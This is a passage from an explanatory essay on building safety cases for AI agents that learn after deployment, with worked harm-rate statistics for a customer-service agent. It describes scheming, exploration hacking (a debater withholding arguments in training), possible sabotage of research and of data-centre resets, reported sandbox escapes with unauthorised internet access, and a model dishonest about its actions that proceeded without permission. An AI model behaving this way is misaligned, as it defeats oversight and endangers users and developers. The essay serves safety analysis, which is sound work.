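Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found similar gaps in a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers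 spent about four person-months on the case and found that DeepMind had left several things unclear:

- DeepMind did not specify whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, guardrails and long-term memory.
- The case applied to "internal deployment", but DeepMind gave few details of who would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. The term could mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
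- DeepMind did not explain what observed behaviour would make the case invalid.

These gaps would be more serious for a learning agent. If the safety case counted long-term memory as part of the system, every saved note would change the system, and the case could lapse on its first day. A case that left memory out would not describe the product people use.

DeepMind also assumed that if one of its models stayed below an alert threshold, any others developed before the next regular test would too. Barrett and colleagues object that developers try to improve situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, because these make a product more useful.

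Some of the missing details may exist in unpublished documents. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company used the case to decide on release or wrote it only as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

### Let updates through a gate

With an update gate, the developer claims that every snapshot reaching users has a risk below the limit. The evidence is a safety case for the first snapshot and a test, fixed in advance, that each later snapshot must pass. The developer doesn't have to predict what the agent will learn, as long as the test is likely to reject unsafe snapshots.

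The test is the weakest step, because a gate can miss anything the test doesn't measure. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its tests. More recently, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, and it more often continued a task without asking permission. This shows that OpenAI was willing to act on a bad result, but not how many unsafe models would pass its tests.

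The safety case lapses when the test no longer resembles current use, when the developer has used up the error allowance, or when the agent changes between tests, for example by writing to its memory.

### Let the agent learn within a limit

The developer can instead claim that harm stays within a limit at every moment, whatever the agent learns. This usually requires a proof about a safety method, such as a bandit method that permits only actions it can show to be safe, or a guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible hypothesis. Ordinary software that caps how often the agent takes a risky action can also enforce a limit.

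The weakest step here is an assumption behind the proof, such as that harm rates stay fixed or that the hypotheses the guardrail considers include a true one. If the assumption is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but the software may still appear to work normally. The developer should therefore turn each assumption into a validity boundary that someone can monitor. For example, if the case assumes that account edits cause harm at most 3% of the time, strong evidence of a higher rate should end the case, even if the agent has stayed within its cap on edits.

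### Tolerate mistakes and train them away

For some agents, a safety case can argue that they make only small mistakes, which the developer can correct through further training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument for an imagined AI system that does research inside an AI company. The main danger is that the system might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. It works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

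The system may be too capable for people to check its work directly, so its training uses debate. One debater breaks an argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true. A model that imitates human judges decides the outcome, and training rewards the debaters accordingly. The rules should make honesty the best strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

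1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit, ε, during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't produce an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 1 could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might hold back a strong counterargument to keep people from learning about it, and its scores could level off even though it wasn't arguing as well as it could. This differs from a bandit problem, where an agent may abandon a good action because of an unlucky start rather than on purpose.

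The case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. One proposed test keeps the first debater fixed and trains the second to beat it. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, the system probably wasn't passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict how much reward unexplored strategies would earn. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

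Claim 3 relies on online training. During deployment, debates judge every answer and action, and the developer retrains the system after every k steps. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T steps, compared with an aligned system, is at most roughly

ρ × k × √T,

where ρ is the most that any single decision can cost. Suppose a wrong credit costs at most $20 and the developer retrains the customer-service agent after every 100 decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 20 × 100 × 100, or $200,000. The agent would lose the same amount by getting every decision wrong, so the bound is useless at that point. After a million decisions, it is $2 million, a tenth of the maximum possible loss. Retraining after every decision would reduce this to $20,000.

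If the objective is imperfect, some mistakes remain however long training continues. Buhl and colleagues account for them by adding a term, ρ times the remaining error rate times T, that grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

For claim 4, suppose the research system takes 1,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the chance of reaching 30 in one run is less than one in a million. If one bad action is enough, the chance of at least one in a run is above 99.99%.

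The assumption that bad actions are independent is weak for a system that might be scheming. A system that took 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others would have the same 1% error rate. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop runs from coordinating, but Buhl and colleagues concede that the system might interfere with the reset or coordinate in some other way. They also note that online training could make the system more capable, so that it could carry out sabotage in fewer actions than the developer had assumed. The safety case would need a validity boundary to cover this possibility.

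The argument fails if one error could be catastrophic. Claim 4 is then false, and claim 3 no longer helps because retraining corrects mistakes only after they happen. A system could behave well in training and wait for a single decisive opportunity. Buhl and colleagues suggest judging several possible actions before the system takes one, but say this would only partly solve the problem. They don't think the argument is strong enough to use with current techniques, even when the stakes are low.

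In the customer-service example, this argument could cover small credits but not an action that might expose every customer's data.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The four arguments make claims about different kinds of risk, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Claim | Offline evidence | Online evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot risk is below a limit | A log that covers the snapshot's actions, or tests of a frozen copy on stored inputs | Fresh trials of the frozen snapshot |
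| The next update's risk is below a limit | A log that played no part in training or choosing the update, reweighted to match it, or a well-protected test set | A small trial of the update, or a comparison of its choices with the current version's on live inputs |
| Cumulative risk is below a limit | Many replays from the log with learning switched on, if the log covers what the agent might do | Many long trials with learning switched on, or a limit on harm that holds throughout, with monitoring of its assumptions |

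A fixed dataset can also help to set the limits for live learning, as the customer-service example shows.

### Three cases for the customer-service agent

Suppose the developer of the customer-service agent wants to claim that it will harm fewer than 0.3% of customers, or 30 in 10,000. The log contains 16 harms in 10,000 interactions.

In the frozen case, the developer releases the policy that produced the log, so the log needs no reweighting. With 16 harms, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.24%. The developer can therefore claim that the agent will cause no more than about 24 harms on average in the next 10,000 interactions. The safety case no longer holds if the policy changes or if different kinds of customers start to contact the agent.

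The log can't support a similar claim about catastrophes. Even if it contains none, the zero-harm bound still allows an average of three in the next 10,000 interactions.

In the gated case, each new snapshot must pass a test of 10,000 fresh trials. Under the shrinking allowances described earlier, the first update has an error allowance of 2.5%. Its snapshot passes if it causes at most 19 harms, because a snapshot with a harm rate of 0.3% would do that well only about 2.2% of the time. A snapshot as safe as the original would pass about 85% of the time.

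The test allows some harms because a test that allowed none would reject too many good updates. About 1,230 harm-free trials would also be enough to rule out a harm rate of 0.3%, but a snapshot as safe as the original would complete that many without causing harm only 15% of the time.

By the tenth update, the allowance is 0.045% and the pass mark falls to 13 harms. An equally safe snapshot would then pass only about 32% of the time, unless the developer used a larger test. The allowances for all updates add up to 5%, and the 0.3% limit for the first snapshot, which is based on the log, has an error rate of about 0.4%. The chance that the developer ever releases an unsafe snapshot is therefore at most about 5.4%. If the trials use real customers, each test of an equally safe snapshot causes about 15 harms.

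For the live-learning case, suppose software outside the agent enforces the caps described earlier (10% of interactions for credits and 5% for account edits). The developer doesn't know the true harm rates, so it has to use upper bounds from the log. If each action gets a third of the 5% error allowance, all three bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence.

| Action | Logged rounds | Harms | Upper bound on harm rate |
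|---|---|---|---|
| A (answer from the help pages) | 9,000 | 9 | 0.20% |
| B (issue a credit) | 900 | 5 | 1.37% |
| C (edit the account) | 100 | 2 | 7.5% |

The bound for the riskiest permitted mix is

0.85 × 0.20% + 0.10 × 1.37% + 0.05 × 7.5% ≈ 0.68%,

which is more than twice the limit. A normal approximation for the whole mix gives about 0.37%, which is also too high and less reliable with so few harms.

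The developer could meet the limit by capping credits at 2% of interactions and edits at 1%, which brings the bound to just under 0.3%. The agent could then learn continuously, but it would issue far fewer credits than the frozen snapshot, which issues them in 9% of interactions. The case for freezing can use the log's total of 16 harms, while the case for live learning must assume the worst plausible harm rate for each action. The live-learning case also depends on those rates staying the same, so it no longer holds if fraudsters start to target the agent or if the agent learns to edit the riskiest accounts.

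### Keeping a case up to date

Researchers had already proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which developers would revise as new evidence arrived. Lee and colleagues build on this idea by linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements. Their proposed software would update the case after each round of testing, help a regulator check it and store the approved versions.

They also explain why such updates may not be enough. Developers sometimes discover a system's abilities only after deployment, so a case may lack a claim about an ability nobody anticipated. Developers also often compare an AI system with existing staff or software that nobody formally certified. A live measurement could then show that the agent was no worse than its predecessor without showing that either was safe.

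Live measurements also take time to reveal a change. Suppose the developer sets an alarm for ten harms within any 1,000 interactions. At a steady harm rate of 0.3%, a given block of 1,000 would contain ten or more only about 0.1% of the time. If the agent switched entirely to editing accounts, a harm would occur about every 50 interactions, and the alarm would sound after eight or nine more harms. Those harms may be tolerable if each is a small loss of money. But if customers take a month to notice their losses, the alarm will sound a month late.

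*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses forecasts to account for the time it takes to fix problems. Its hypothetical developer wants to prevent novices from causing large-scale harm with an AI assistant. Before release, testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer estimates the risk from the effort this takes. The testers continue after release and watch for new methods that real attackers might use. If fixing a problem takes a month, the developer has to act when the risk forecast for a month ahead approaches the limit. The forecast must also allow for the safeguards suddenly failing.

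This approach can reveal a weakness before anyone exploits it. To apply it to a learning agent, the developer would also have to forecast how a month of learning would change the agent. A faster way to stop or reverse learning would make the forecast easier by shortening the period it has to cover.

### Safety cases for training runs

An agent can cause harm before release if it acts outside its test environment during training. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a network configuration flaw on 20 September 2026 and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

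On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines:

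- Clean the training data, and avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks.
- Track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further work.
- Attack the sandboxes with versions of the model from the current run to find ways out.
- Store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
- Monitor the agents live, and automatically pause a run before a problem leads to harm.

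Most of these measures limit what the model can reach or help people notice when something goes wrong. They would support an argument for learning within a limit, though the guidelines as described don't include a numerical bound on harm. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model. An agent that learns from its users is in training and deployment at the same time, so its developer would need a single safety case covering both.

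A developer can also begin with smaller training runs. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller ones to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Results from a small run may not apply to a larger one, which could produce a more capable model.

### Can evidence from use justify a release?

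Developers disagree about how much a release decision can rely on evidence that they will collect only after release. OpenAI argued in July 2026 that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, so developers also need limited, monitored deployment. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI added safeguards and replayed a small set of those situations. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The first deployment therefore produced test cases for the second, although the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays.

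Nobody can know the results of a trial before it starts, and the people affected by it bear the risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to show adequate safeguards before their models passed a set level of capability. A learning agent might reach that level during use, so the requirement would have to apply to its updates too.

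The two views are compatible if the safety case makes a claim about the release *plan*. If the developer promises to stop the agent after the first harm, the plan allows that harm plus any others that happen before the stop takes effect, whatever the true harm rate. The developer can make that claim before release if people will notice harms quickly and a few harms are tolerable. If a single harm would be catastrophic, promising to stop afterwards doesn't protect against it, so the developer needs strong evidence before release.

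How many harms an agent causes before it stops depends on how fast the stop command works. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt model outputs in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command. A product that receives 400 million requests a day, as Cursor Tab does, would handle about 160,000 more requests in that time.

Staged release puts this kind of plan into practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that deployment has many types and degrees, from access through a company's own servers to publishing the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at first, and more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as access widens.

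The faster a release expands, the less each stage can show about the next. If one stage has no harms, the zero-harm bound still allows an average of 30 in a stage ten times as large, but only six in a stage twice as large, assuming nobody stops the agent. Expanding in small steps therefore gives the developer more chances to find a problem while few people are exposed to it.

Having few users doesn't always limit the damage. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, the long-running model escaped its sandbox and posted code to a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already copied the method. Barrett and colleagues cite a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Releasing that update in stages might have limited the damage because each computer received it separately, but staging helps less when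 a single copy of an agent can affect everyone.

A learning agent changes between stages, so the developer should use the first stage to learn about the actions rather than any one snapshot of the agent. Suppose the live-learning customer-service agent starts with caps of 2% on credits and 1% on account edits, and handles 100,000 customers. If it uses both caps fully and harms occur at their true average rates, the record will contain 97 harms from A, 10 from B and 20 from C.

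The upper bounds then fall to about 0.12% for A, 0.96% for B and 3.2% for C. The developer could raise the caps to 8% for credits and 3% for edits, and the riskiest permitted mix would still have a bound of about 0.28%. This calculation covers one planned check with its own 5% error allowance. To be free to raise the caps at any time, the developer would need confidence sequences, which would be wider.

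The first stage would cause about 127 harms, fewer than the 155 expected from the frozen snapshot over the same period, because the agent would use B much less often. The wider caps would be justified only if the harm rates stayed the same, but fraudsters might not take much interest in the agent until it edited more accounts.
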